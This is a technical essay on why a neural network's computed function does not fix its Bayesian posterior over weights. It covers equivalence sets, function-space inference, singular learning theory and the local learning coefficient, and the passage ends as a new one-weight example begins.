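# Why the function a neural network computes does not fix its Bayesian posterior, and what the geometry of its parameters adds

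## Background: weights, functions and Bayesian inference in a neural network

A neural network is a formula that turns inputs into outputs and contains many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the formula gives good outputs. The result is a function, a rule that assigns one output to each input. Different settings of the weights can give the same function. In Bayesian inference, learning starts with a probability distribution over the possible settings of the weights, and data then shift probability towards the settings that fit them well. The resulting distribution, the posterior, is over weights, but most uses of a network depend only on its function. Researchers disagree about whether the distribution over weights contains any useful information beyond the probabilities of the functions.

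Two small networks, each with one input x, two hidden units and one output, illustrate the problem. Each hidden unit multiplies x by a weight and applies the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The output is a weighted sum of the two hidden units. In the "silent-unit" network, the hidden units compute tanh(x) and tanh(5x), and their output weights are 1 and 0. In the "duplicated" network, both hidden units compute tanh(x), and both output weights are 1/2. Both networks return tanh(x) for every x, so nobody can tell them apart by comparing their outputs.

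The two networks differ internally. At x = 1, the hidden activations of the silent-unit network are 0.762 and 0.9999, while those of the duplicated network are both 0.762. Deleting one tanh(x) unit reduces the silent-unit network's output to zero but only halves the duplicated network's output. If a Bayesian models noisy data from tanh(x) with a network of two hidden units, should they consider one arrangement more probable than the other?

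Two programs can compute the same function by different steps, as bubble sort and merge sort do when they sort a list. Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, object that statistical learning theory often treats models as functions and ignores how those functions are implemented. A network's internal algorithm is the way it computes its function. The toy case compares one working unit with two half-strength ones. "Algorithm" is a strong word for such a small difference, but the case is simple enough to work out in full.

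### Parameters, functions and equivalence sets

A parameter, written w, is one complete setting of all the network's weights. (In everyday machine-learning talk each single weight is a parameter, and a large model has billions of them. Here w is one point in a space with as many dimensions as the network has weights.) Each w gives a function f_w, and the rule that sends w to f_w is the parameter-function map, a term that Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, take over from earlier work by Valle-Pérez and others. All the parameters that compute one given function f make up its equivalence set:

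{ w : f_w = f }

Mathematicians call this set a fibre. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) calls it a "neutral space", after biologists' term for all the genotypes that produce the same phenotype.

Some members of an equivalence set differ only trivially. Swapping two hidden units, together with their weights, leaves the output unchanged, and so does reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a tanh unit, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Fefferman and Markel proved in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* that, under conditions almost every tanh network meets, perfect knowledge of the outputs determines the number of layers, the number of units and every weight, up to these swaps and sign flips.

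The exceptions include networks with redundant units. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, calls a parameter reducible if fewer hidden units could compute the same function. Very few parameters are reducible, but learning does not pick parameters at random, and Farrugia-Roberts suggests that reducible ones may be attractive solutions because their functions need fewer units. The set of parameters that compute the same function is also much richer when those parameters are reducible. In networks with one hidden layer, a path of straight segments connects any two parameters in this set without changing the function, and seven segments are enough if half the hidden units could compute it.

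In other architectures, every function has a continuous family of parameters. A two-layer linear network computes y = W2·W1·x, where W1 and W2 are weight matrices. Replacing W1 with Q·W1 and W2 with W2·Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, keeps the product the same but changes the hidden layer. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) show how much this sort of freedom allows. Without any training, they chose optimal weights for a small classification task so that the hidden activity for its items, plotted as points, forms a picture of an elephant.

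### A network with a spare unit

The two networks from the opening belong to one family:

f_w(x) = a1·tanh(b1·x) + a2·tanh(b2·x)

A parameter is w = (a1, b1, a2, b2), a point in four dimensions. Let the true function be f_0(x) = a0·tanh(b0·x), with a0 and b0 both nonzero. One unit would be enough to compute it, so the network has a unit to spare. Up to swaps and sign flips, there are three ways to arrange the units:

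- The second unit is silent because its outgoing weight is zero: a1 = a0, b1 = b0, a2 = 0, and b2 can be anything.
- The second unit is silent because its incoming weight is zero: a1 = a0, b1 = b0, b2 = 0, and a2 can be anything, since tanh(0) = 0.
- The units are duplicates: b1 = b2 = b0, and a1 and a2 can be any two numbers with a1 + a2 = a0.

Each arrangement leaves one number free, so each is a straight line in the four-dimensional space. Counting all the swaps and flips, there are twelve lines, and together they form a connected set. For example, the line with a2 = 0 crosses the line with b2 = 0 where both weights are zero, and it crosses the duplicated line at b2 = b0. Farrugia-Roberts finds the same three ways of adding a redundant unit in networks whose units also have biases (constants added before the tanh). In those networks, however, a unit with zero incoming weight contributes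 a constant, which the output bias has to cancel.

To show that the list is complete, we can borrow an idea from Fefferman and Markel and let x take complex values. We flip signs so that b0, b1 and b2 are all at least zero, and ignore any unit with b = 0 because it contributes nothing. The function tanh(b·x) goes to infinity at x = iπ/(2b), which is closer to zero the larger b is. Among several tanh terms with different values of b, the one with the largest b therefore goes to infinity at a point where the others are finite and cannot cancel it. So if f_w − f_0 is zero everywhere, the terms that share a value of b must cancel among themselves. Either one unit cancels −a0·tanh(b0·x) alone and the other contributes nothing, or both units have b = b0 and their outgoing weights add up to a0.

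The example is useful because the network has a spare unit. If the true function needed both units, its equivalence set would be eight isolated points, all related by swaps and flips. With a spare unit, the set contains points that no swaps or flips turn into one another, and the posterior can give the regions around them different amounts of probability.

### Prior, likelihood, posterior and excess loss

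To do Bayesian inference with the network, one needs a probability for each possible output. The usual choice for numerical outputs is y = f_w(x) plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², which gives a distribution p(y | x, w). The prior φ(w) is a density that says how plausible each parameter is before any data. The likelihood of w for a dataset D of n input-output pairs is the product

p(D | w) = p(y1 | x1, w) · p(y2 | x2, w) · … · p(yn | xn, w),

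the probability density of the observed outputs if w were the right parameter. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

p(w | D) = φ(w) · p(D | w) / Z

Here Z is the integral of φ(w) · p(D | w) over all parameters, and dividing by it makes the total probability equal to one. A parameter has high posterior density if it was plausible beforehand and fits the data well.

The posterior p(w | D) is a density, so any single parameter w has probability zero and only a region of parameters can have positive probability. The posterior mass of a region is the integral of p(w | D) over it. Murfet and Troiani compare candidate explanations by the mass of a small neighbourhood around each. Two members of one equivalence set have equal likelihoods on every possible dataset, so the ratio of their posterior densities always equals the ratio of their prior densities. Their neighbours, however, can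 compute slightly different functions and fit the data better or worse.

A prior on parameters also produces a prior on functions. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) describes the prior on functions as the push-forward of the prior on parameters under the parameter-function map. The prior probability of a function is the total prior probability of its equivalence set. In the two-unit network, this probability is zero for f_0 because its equivalence set is a few lines, which have no volume in four dimensions. A Bayesian therefore has to consider functions close to f_0 instead.

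The last definition measures how wrong a parameter is. Let q(y | x) be the true distribution of outputs and q(x) the distribution that inputs come from. The excess loss K(w) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the model:

K(w) = average of log [ q(y | x) / p(y | x, w) ] over fresh pairs (x, y) from the true distribution

This is the log-probability that the model gives up per example, on average, compared with somebody who knows the truth. It is never negative, and it is zero only where the model is exactly right. With Gaussian noise it reduces to a mean squared error,

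K(w) = (1 / 2σ²) · average of (f_w(x) − f_0(x))² over inputs x.

K uses the true distribution and so needs infinite data to compute. The training loss is its counterpart on the n examples at hand.

### What makes a model singular

Textbook statistics mostly deals with regular models, in which each distribution comes from only one parameter value and every small step away from that value changes the distribution in proportion to the step. K(w) then curves upwards in all directions from the true parameter. A singular model breaks at least one of these conditions, because different parameter values give the same distribution or because some small changes to the parameter have no first-order effect on it. The second failure can occur without the first. In the one-weight model f_w(x) = w³·x, each function comes from only one value of w, yet a step of size t from w = 0 changes the slope by only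 t³.

Networks with hidden units are singular because the data constrain a hidden unit only through the output. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006), in *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds*, trace the problem to silent and duplicated units, and the two-unit example has both. When a2 = 0, the weight b2 into the second unit has no effect, because the output changes with b2 at the rate a2·x·(1 − tanh²(b2·x)), which is zero for every x. When b2 = 0, a2 has no effect, because the output changes with a2 at the rate tanh(b2·x), which is also zero for every x. When b1 = b2, a1 and a2 affect the output in the same way, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount does not change the output. In each case, the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the distribution of the data responds to small changes in the weights, is zero in some direction. Much of classical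 statistics needs the inverse of this matrix, which does not exist at these points.

Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, classes neural networks, mixture models, Boltzmann machines and matrix factorisations as singular, and says that nearly all models that extract hidden structure are singular too. In a singular model, the parameters with K(w) = 0 can form an infinite set that crosses itself, like the twelve lines, and in general no Gaussian approximates the posterior near that set.

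### Agreement everywhere and agreement on the training data

"The same function" can mean the same outputs on the training inputs or the same outputs on every input, and the argument over weights and functions depends on this distinction. If the true function is again tanh(x) and the training inputs are −1, 0 and 1, with no noise, the parameter a1 = 1.648, b1 = 0.5, a2 = 0 reproduces all three training outputs to three decimal places. But the network computes a different function, because at x = 3 it returns 1.49 where the true function gives 0.995.

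Someone who assigns probabilities only to functions can handle such a pair, because the two functions are different and can have different probabilities. A new observation at x = 3 would help to decide between them. The case from the opening is harder, because the two parameters agree on every input and no observation can distinguish them. So an example in which two networks fit the same training set but compute different functions, and one has more posterior mass around it, does not show whether weights carry information beyond the function.

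In the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, all the weights that reach the lowest training error give the same outputs on the training inputs. If those inputs leave some directions of the input space unexplored, the network's response to those directions is arbitrary. Braun and colleagues then require the overall map W2·W1 to be as small as possible, which fixes the output for every input. The hidden layer's response to the training inputs remains as free to vary as before, so this freedom is not a by-product of missing data.

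Some authors use "function" in a sense between the two. Mingard and colleagues study two-class classifiers and identify a function by its labels on a training set and a test set. They only consider networks that get every training label right, so with a test set of 100 images, a function is a string of 100 zeros and ones. They describe this as a coarse-graining, and it lets them estimate the probability of a function by counting. Two networks with the same function in this sense can still label images outside both sets differently.

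The excess loss has a similar limit, because K(w) = 0 guarantees agreement only on inputs that q(x) can produce. This doesn't matter for the two-unit network, because sums of tanh curves are so smooth (analytic) that any two that agree on an interval agree everywhere. Murfet and Troiani study computer programs whose inputs come from a finite list, and they count two programs as equally correct if both are right on the whole list.

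### The functional and the parametric view

On the functional view, a probability distribution over functions completely describes Bayesian inference about a network, and the weights merely represent those functions. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) argue similarly in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, explaining how well networks generalise by the distribution over solutions that a distribution over parameters induces.

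On the parametric view, the distribution over parameters contains further information, including how the network computes its function. Murfet and Troiani defend a version they call structural Bayesianism, in which the posterior depends on an algorithm's internal structure as well as its predictions.

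## The functional view: what probabilities over functions settle and what they leave open

Under the usual noise models, the probability of the observed outputs depends on the weights w only through the function f_w. So if we know how much probability the prior over weights gives to each function, we can apply Bayes' rule to functions alone and get exactly the same predictions as a calculation over weights. Ortega, Masegosa and Nielsen (2026), in *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes*, give this as the reason to treat Bayesian prediction as a distribution over functions.

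### Why functions are enough for prediction

Write L(D | f) for the likelihood of the dataset D under the function f. The assumption is that p(D | w) = L(D | f_w) for every w. As before, the induced prior P(F) of a set F of functions is the total prior probability of the parameters that compute them. To get the posterior probability of F, one integrates φ(w) · L(D | f_w) over the same parameters and divides by Z. The likelihood has a single value on each equivalence set, so the integral over weights becomes an integral over functions:

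P(F | D) = (1/Z) · ∫_F L(D | f) dP(f), with Z = ∫ L(D | f) dP(f) over all functions

The right-hand side contains the likelihood and the induced prior, but no weights. A prediction for a new input x* is an average over the posterior, and the weights drop out of it for the same reason:

p(y* | x*, D) = ∫ p(y* | x*, w) · p(w | D) dw = ∫ p(y* | x*, f) dP(f | D)

Error bars follow in the same way, and so does the expected cost of any decision whose consequences depend only on outputs.

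When the labels have no noise, Mingard and colleagues use a likelihood of 1 for functions that get every training label right and 0 for all others. The posterior probability of a function that gets every label right is then its prior probability divided by the total prior probability of all such functions.

It follows that two networks with different architectures but the same induced prior make the same predictions after every dataset. Something close to this happens in practice. In *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025), a network with one wide hidden layer and a learned activation function matches or beats deep networks at reproducing a chosen prior on functions, and also does at least as well on the resulting posterior. If two such networks matched exactly, someone who only wanted predictions could choose the one that needs less computation.

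### What data cannot change

Suppose a network reads two binary inputs and answers yes or no. There are four possible input pairs, and so sixteen Boolean functions, or ways to assign yes or no to those pairs. Two separate regions of weights, A and B, compute exclusive-or (yes if exactly one input is on), and no other weights do. Region A has prior mass 0.03 and region B has 0.01, so the induced prior gives exclusive-or a probability of 0.04.

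Suppose the true function is exclusive-or and the labels have no noise. Once two of the four inputs have been labeled, four functions are still possible. Suppose their prior probabilities add up to 0.16. Once all four have been labeled, only exclusive-or is left.

| Inputs seen | Prior mass still possible | Probability of A | Probability of B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3 to 1 |
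| two | 0.16 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 3 to 1 |
| all four | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 to 1 |

Label noise does not change the ratio. If each label is wrong with probability 0.1, a dataset of n examples with k labels that disagree with exclusive-or has likelihood 0.9^(n−k) · 0.1^k in both regions, so Bayes' rule multiplies 0.03 and 0.01 by the same number, however large n is.

The data favoured the function that both regions compute, so the probability of each region rose by the same factor of 25. Someone who looked only at region A's rise from 3% to 75% could mistake it for evidence that the data favoured A's way of computing the function.

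The general proof takes one line. For a parameter w that computes f,

p(w | f, D) = p(D | w) · p(w | f) / p(D | f) = L(D | f) · p(w | f) / L(D | f) = p(w | f)

Multiplying by the posterior of the function gives the factorisation of the parameter posterior:

p(w | D) = p(f_w | D) · p(w | f_w)

Data change only the first factor. The second is the prior conditional on the function, which the function alone does not determine. Someone who is certain that the function is exclusive-or still can't work out the 3-to-1 split between the two regions, because a network with prior masses of 0.02 and 0.02 would make the same predictions after every dataset but have a 1-to-1 split.

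The same thing happens with continuous weights. Take a network with one linear hidden unit, f(x) = a·b·x, and give a and b independent standard Gaussian priors. The data constrain only the slope s = a·b. As they accumulate around a slope of 1, the posterior closes in on the hyperbola a·b = 1 but stays spread out along it. Given s = 1, the conditional density of a is proportional to

exp(−(a² + 1/a²)/2) / |a|

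The value of *a* is therefore about six times as likely to lie in a narrow interval near 1 as in one of equal width near 2. This factor comes entirely from the prior, and no number of measurements of the slope will change it.

### The same fact elsewhere in statistics

Statisticians call a parameter unidentified when different values of it give the same distribution of data. They have argued for decades about how much this matters to a Bayesian. Dennis Lindley remarked in 1971 that unidentifiability "causes no real difficulty in the Bayesian approach". Gustafson, in *Concluding Thoughts*, repeats the remark along with its justification, which is that if a parameter is absent from the likelihood, the data do not change its distribution given the other parameters. Its overall distribution can still change, as region A's probability did, because the data change the probabilities of the other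 parameters. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, was more cautious and wrote that there is "no Bayesian free lunch". A proper prior always gives a posterior, but for some quantities that posterior is identical to the prior.

San Martín and González (2010), in *Bayesian identifiability*, recommend a more drastic response. In their example, two of a parameter's three possible values give every observation the same probability, so the posterior of each is a fixed share of the pair's. They advise replacing the model with one that treats the pair as a single value, so that neither member has its own probability. This is the strictest form of the functional view. Applied to the Boolean network, it would remove the question of A against B from the model.

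In econometrics, Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, call the second factor an "unrevisable prior" and use a whole class of priors instead of committing to one. In the Boolean case, this would mean keeping the prior probability of exclusive-or at 0.04 and allowing every possible split between A and B. After all the data, the probability of A could then be anything from 0 to 1, because the data don't help distinguish A from B.

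### Working in function space

Wolpert (1993) wrote *Bayesian Backpropagation Over I-O Functions Rather Than Weights* because standard training looked for the most probable weights, which need not give the most probable function. Wolpert wrote down the density over functions induced by a distribution over weights, and noted that the average prediction is the same whether one integrates over weights or functions.

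Several weight settings can compute the same function, so to get a usable formula, Wolpert assumed that each function has the same number k of weight settings, all equally probable. This sets the second factor in the factorisation to 1/k. The assumption is reasonable for settings that differ only by swaps and sign flips, since common priors give those equal probability. Wolpert excluded degenerate settings, such as networks with silent or duplicated units, and treated them separately. The induced density is infinite at the function such a network computes, although that exact function still has probability zero. Wolpert took this as a reason, before any data are seen, to remove hidden units or make them equal.

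Most later work in function space has a practical motive. Exact posteriors for networks are too hard to compute, so researchers use variational inference, which searches a manageable family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior. The search maximises the average log-likelihood minus the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior to the candidate distribution. *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) moved this calculation from weights to functions, because sensible priors are hard to express in terms of weights. On 20 points from the curve y = x³, the predictions of a standard weight-based method changed drastically with the size of the network, while those of the function-based method stayed consistent among the larger networks.

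The factorisation explains what a weight-based method loses. If q is the candidate distribution and p the prior, the divergence over weights splits into two parts:

KL(q(w) ‖ p(w)) = KL(q(f) ‖ p(f)) + average over f from q of KL(q(w | f) ‖ p(w | f))

The last term cannot be negative, so the divergence over functions is never larger than the one over weights. Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*, prove this inequality and show that the two are equal if every parameter has its own function. In the Boolean network, suppose the data rule out every function except exclusive-or, and the candidate puts all its probability on region A. Its predictions are perfect, but its divergence is log(1/0.03) = 3.51 over weights and only log(1/0.04) = 3.22 over functions. The weight-based score therefore includes a penalty of 0.29 for getting the split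 between A and B wrong, even though that split does not affect predictions. For the exact posterior the last term is zero, because data do not change p(w | f). As measured by the divergence, the whole change from prior to posterior is therefore a change in the probabilities of functions.

But computing a divergence between distributions over functions is difficult. Sun and colleagues proved that it equals the supremum of the divergences between the distributions of function values at finite sets of inputs. They first chose the inputs adversarially, but the networks generalised badly. The chosen inputs tended to lie close to the training data, so nothing kept the network close to the prior elsewhere. They then sampled inputs from the training set and from the region where they wanted predictions.

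Burt and colleagues found that the divergence is infinite if the prior is a non-degenerate Gaussian process (a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian) and the candidate is an ordinary network with finitely many weights. It is also infinite between two networks of different widths with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which return zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. With a single input, each ReLU puts one kink in the function, so a random network with two units almost always has two kinks and one with three units has three. The divergence is infinite because the two distributions have practically no functions in common. Exact functions can therefore carry a good deal of information about the network that produced them.

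Researchers have found several ways around these obstacles:

- Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, replace the network with a linear approximation around its average weights, which makes the distribution of outputs Gaussian and the divergence easy to compute. They report better uncertainty estimates than weight-based methods, including on a medical diagnosis task.
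- *Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) keeps a prior on weights and multiplies it by a penalty on the function's values at chosen points, which is always finite. Since the penalty depends only on the function, it acts like a likelihood: it changes the induced prior and leaves p(w | f) as it was.
- Ortega and colleagues draw a function from the prior, replace its values at a few chosen inputs, and spread the correction to other inputs according to how function values vary together in the prior. Their method only needs samples from the prior, so the prior can be a simulator with no weights at all.

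The simulator is perhaps the best example in support of the functional view. *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2025) points out that people mostly have prior knowledge about the function, for example that it is smooth or periodic. Hardly anyone has prior beliefs about an individual weight.

### Measuring the induced prior

For small networks with discrete outputs, one can estimate the induced prior by counting. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) sampled up to ten billion random weight settings for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs and one binary output. They recorded which function each setting computed. Seven binary inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38.

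Some functions came up again and again in the sample of ten billion, which would almost never contain the same function twice if all functions were equally probable. The probabilities closely followed a law in which the function of rank r has probability 1/(r · ln 2^128). By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, and the range from most to least common covers an estimated 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is an extrapolation, since a sample of ten billion can only reveal about ten orders of magnitude. The relation between rank and probability changed little when Valle Pérez and colleagues drew the weights from other distributions. The common functions were simple by several measures.

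This is strong evidence that the first factor matters. An extremely uneven prior on functions can make a network more likely to learn some functions than others that fit the training data equally well. Mingard and colleagues have since compared such probabilities with the results of ordinary training. But the count for a function adds up all the weight settings that compute it, so a probability of 1.1% could come from one arrangement of units or from a thousand. Finding out which requires recording the weights as well as the function.

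### The premise that only predictions matter

The proofs hold regardless of what a network is used for, but concluding that the second factor is unimportant also requires assuming that only predictions matter. Burt and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. Wolpert thought people would rarely care more about the weights than about the function they give, and *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* takes a similar position. *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) gives a different reason for putting the prior on functions: weights "are not interpretable", a reason that would be weaker if researchers learned to interpret them.

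The premise is plainly right for forecasting, but it can fail in other fields, as a medical example from San Martín and González shows. The rate of positive results from a diagnostic test depends on how common the disease is, how often the test detects it, and how often the test clears healthy people. If 20% of people are ill and the test is right 90% of the time for both the ill and the healthy, 26% of results are positive. If 10% are ill and the test is right 80% of the time for both groups, 26% are again positive. The difference doesn't matter for predicting the next test result, but it does matter to a health ministry, which can't determine which case it is in however many more results it collects from the same test.

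Someone who wants to know a network's internal algorithm is in the ministry's position, but can collect another kind of data, for example by deleting hidden units. Deletion affects the two tanh networks from the opening differently. If the dataset includes such measurements, the likelihood no longer depends on w only through f_w, and the data can separate the two networks. A defender of the functional view could reply that the choice of deleted unit is another input, and that the two networks compute different functions of the longer list of inputs. That seems fair, but ordinary training data contain no deletions, so they cannot separate the two networks in this way.

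Ordinary data can still bear on internal structure. The posterior ratio between two parameters is fixed only if their functions agree exactly. In the Boolean network, whole regions of parameters compute the same function, because small changes to the weights do not flip a yes-or-no answer. In the tanh network, nearby parameters compute slightly different functions, so data can change the ratio between a region around the silent-unit parameter and one around the duplicated parameter.

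The functional view can even account for this. Almost every function the two-unit tanh network can compute determines its weights up to swapping the units and flipping signs. So if a region of weight space includes all its swapped and flipped copies, its posterior mass equals the posterior probability of a set of functions. The full distribution over functions therefore fixes almost everything about this network's distribution over weights. But the function tanh(x) alone does not determine how the mass near it divides between the two arrangements, which depends on how quickly the network's function moves away from tanh(x) as the weights change.

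## How the shape of the loss near a parameter sets its posterior mass

If a network's function changes slowly as the weights move away from a correct parameter, many nearby parameters remain plausible even given a large dataset. To find the posterior mass of the region around that parameter, we have to measure the volume of nearly correct parameters there.

### The volume of nearly correct parameters

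Take a parameter w* with K(w*) = 0 and a small region U around it. For a small positive number ε, let V(ε) be the prior probability of the part of U where the excess loss is below ε:

V(ε) = ∫ φ(w) dw over all w in U with K(w) < ε

As ε goes to zero, V(ε) usually does too, and what matters is how fast. Watanabe found that for a wide class of models it follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

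Here c is a positive constant, the exponent λ is a positive rational number called the local learning coefficient, and m is a positive integer called the multiplicity. In algebraic geometry and many statistics papers, λ is also called the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). Watanabe defined λ and m for the whole parameter space. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) applied them to the neighbourhood of a single parameter in *The Local Learning Coefficient*.

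When λ is low, many nearby parameters remain nearly correct as ε shrinks. If m = 1, halving ε multiplies V(ε) by 2^(−λ), so Lau and colleagues describe λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small.

### Reading λ from the shape of the loss

With one weight, we can find λ by measuring the interval where the excess loss K is below ε. Let u be the weight minus its correct value. If K = u², the interval runs from −ε^(1/2) to ε^(1/2), so its length is proportional to ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. If K = u⁴, the length is proportional to ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the two intervals have lengths 0.02 and 0.2. If K doesn't depend on u, the interval doesn't shrink as ε does, and λ = 0.

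When several weights make separate contributions that add up, their exponents add up as well. Suppose

K = c1·u1^(2k1) + c2·u2^(2k2) + … + cd·ud^(2kd)

with every c positive. The region where K < ε is then roughly a box whose side in direction j is proportional to ε^(1/(2kj)), so each direction adds 1/(2kj) to λ. *On Higher-Order Geometric Refinements of Classical Covariance Asymptotics* (2026) proves this and gives the exact constants. At a regular point K rises quadratically in all d directions, so λ = d/2. Replacing one quadratic direction with one that rises as u⁴ lowers λ by 1/4, and replacing it with a flat direction lowers λ by 1/2. For example, three weights with K = u1² + u2⁴, where the third has no effect, have λ = 3/4, compared with 3/2 at a regular point.

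For this reason, people often describe 2λ as an effective number of dimensions. An introductory essay, *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, explains that the rank of the Fisher information matrix is not a good substitute because it counts only the quadratic directions. For K = u⁴ the rank is zero, as if the weight had no effect on the model.

Multiplicity comes in when the contributions multiply. Take K = u²·v² on the square where u and v run from −1 to 1. K is zero on both axes, which cross at the centre. The area where K < ε works out as

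4·√ε + 2·√ε·log(1/ε)

so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For K = u² on the same square, the area is just 4·√ε, which gives the same λ but m = 1. At ε = 0.000001, the cross has about eight times as much nearly correct area as the single line. In general, when K is a product of powers of separate weights, λ is the smallest of the individual exponents and m is the number of weights that tie for it. So K = u²·v⁴ has λ = 1/4 and m = 1.

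Most excess losses are neither sums nor products of this kind, but by a theorem of Hironaka, suitable changes of coordinates turn any analytic K into a product of powers near each point. The calculation must also include how much the new coordinates stretch or shrink volume. If K contains the factor uj^(2kj) and the volume element contains |uj|^hj, then λ is the smallest value of (hj + 1)/(2kj). For example, K = x² + y² is not a product, but substituting x = u and y = u·v gives K = u²·(1 + v²), with area element |u| du dv. Here k = 1 and h = 1, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which agrees with d/2 for two weights. Because hj and kj are integers, λ is always rational.

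Finding such coordinates is hard for a model of any size. Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, made the calculation easier by replacing K with a simpler sum of squares that stays within constant factors of it. Lin computes the threshold from the functions inside the squares, which gives 2λ instead of λ. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) follows the same convention, so the thresholds in such papers must be halved to get λ.

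### From volume to posterior mass

As a first step, replace the loss on the actual sample with its long-run average. Up to factors that all regions share, the posterior mass of U is then

Z_U(n) = ∫ exp(−n·K(w)) φ(w) dw over w in U

The exponential depends on w only through its excess loss, so we can group together all parameters with the same excess loss t. If T is the largest excess loss in U, this gives

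Z_U(n) = ∫ exp(−n·t) dV(t), for t from 0 to T

Integrating by parts turns this into

Z_U(n) = exp(−n·T)·V(T) + n · ∫ exp(−n·t)·V(t) dt

The first term shrinks exponentially and soon becomes negligible. In the other term, substitute s = n·t:

Z_U(n) ≈ ∫ exp(−s)·V(s/n) ds, for s from 0 to n·T

Now insert the volume law. It gives V(s/n) ≈ c · s^λ · n^(−λ) · (log n − log s)^(m−1). The factor exp(−s) makes large values of s irrelevant, so for large n we can ignore log s next to log n. What remains is the integral of s^λ·exp(−s), which is the gamma function Γ(λ + 1), a smooth extension of the factorial. The result is

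Z_U(n) ≈ c · Γ(λ + 1) · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1)

For λ between 0 and 1, Γ(λ + 1) lies between 0.88 and 1, so the mass is close to V(1/n). This is expected because n examples can confidently rule out a parameter only if its excess loss is well above 1/n. The parameters that remain are roughly those with excess loss below 1/n, and V(1/n) is their prior probability.

### Watanabe's formula and its conditions

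Real datasets are finite samples, so the actual posterior depends on the training loss L_n(w), the average of −log p(y | x, w) over the n examples. The local free energy of U is minus the logarithm of its unnormalised posterior mass:

F_n(U) = −log ∫ exp(−n·L_n(w)) φ(w) dw over w in U

Watanabe's theorem, in the local form that Lau and colleagues give, is

F_n(U) = n·L_n(w*) + λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + O_p(1)

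The last term is random but does not grow with n. The terms in λ and m come from taking the negative logarithm of the mass law above. A region with lower free energy has more posterior mass.

Sampling noise does not change the exponent. Watanabe writes n times the sampled excess loss as n·K(w) − √(n·K(w))·ξ(w), where ξ is a random function that is approximately Gaussian for large n. Most of the mass is at parameters where n·K(w) is around 1, so the noise term there is also around 1. The noise therefore multiplies the mass by a random factor that does not grow or shrink systematically with n.

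In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the formula reduces to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score with a penalty of ½·log n for each weight. The total penalty is the same at every parameter in a regular model, but it can differ between regions of parameter space in a singular model.

The theorem requires several conditions:

- The parameters form a closed, bounded set with boundaries given by analytic inequalities, and the log-likelihood ratio is analytic in the weights.
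- The prior density is positive at w*.
- No parameter in U has a lower average loss than w*, and none with an equal loss has a lower λ.
- The average squared log-likelihood ratio between w* and w is at most a constant times K(w) (or, if no parameter is exactly right, the rise in average loss from w* to w). Watanabe calls this relatively finite variance. It holds automatically if some parameter is exactly right, as in all the examples here.

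When a model is singular and no parameter is exactly right, the variance condition can fail, and the free energy can behave differently. Lau and colleagues say they do not know how reasonable the condition is for networks trained on real data. The theorem also keeps the number of weights fixed while n grows. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, object that such a theorem does not directly cover networks with more weights than examples, and that its conditions are often hard to check. They prove bounds that hold at finite n and still depend on λ, but these bounds concern average prediction error, not how the posterior divides between regions.

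For that division, take two regions U1 and U2 around parameters that compute the same function. Their training losses are equal on every dataset, so the terms in n·L_n cancel, and the log odds of U1 against U2 are

(λ2 − λ1)·log n + (m1 − m2)·log log n + O_p(1)

The odds therefore grow roughly as n^(λ2 − λ1) in favour of the region with the lower λ. *Patterning* (2026) uses Watanabe's name for this, "internal model selection", because the competing solutions belong to one model. If the values of λ are equal, the region with the higher multiplicity gains, as *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) points out. However, it gains only by powers of log n, and log n is just 13.8 at a million examples.

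*Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) applies the same rule to people who learn from experience. In its example, two accounts of a person's ability and circumstances fit the evidence equally well. One requires a single coincidence, which gives λ = 1/2, and the other requires two separate coincidences, so the posterior concentrates on the first.

### A model with two right answers

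A model with a single weight w shows all of this in numbers. It has no inputs, and its output y is normal with variance 1 and mean

g(w) = (w + 1)·(w − 1)²

The prior on w is uniform on [−2, 2], so its density is 1/4. The true mean is 0. Both w = −1 and w = +1 give exactly this mean, so they make up one equivalence set. The excess loss is K(w) = g(w)²/2. (*DSLT 1* uses a loss of the same shape.)

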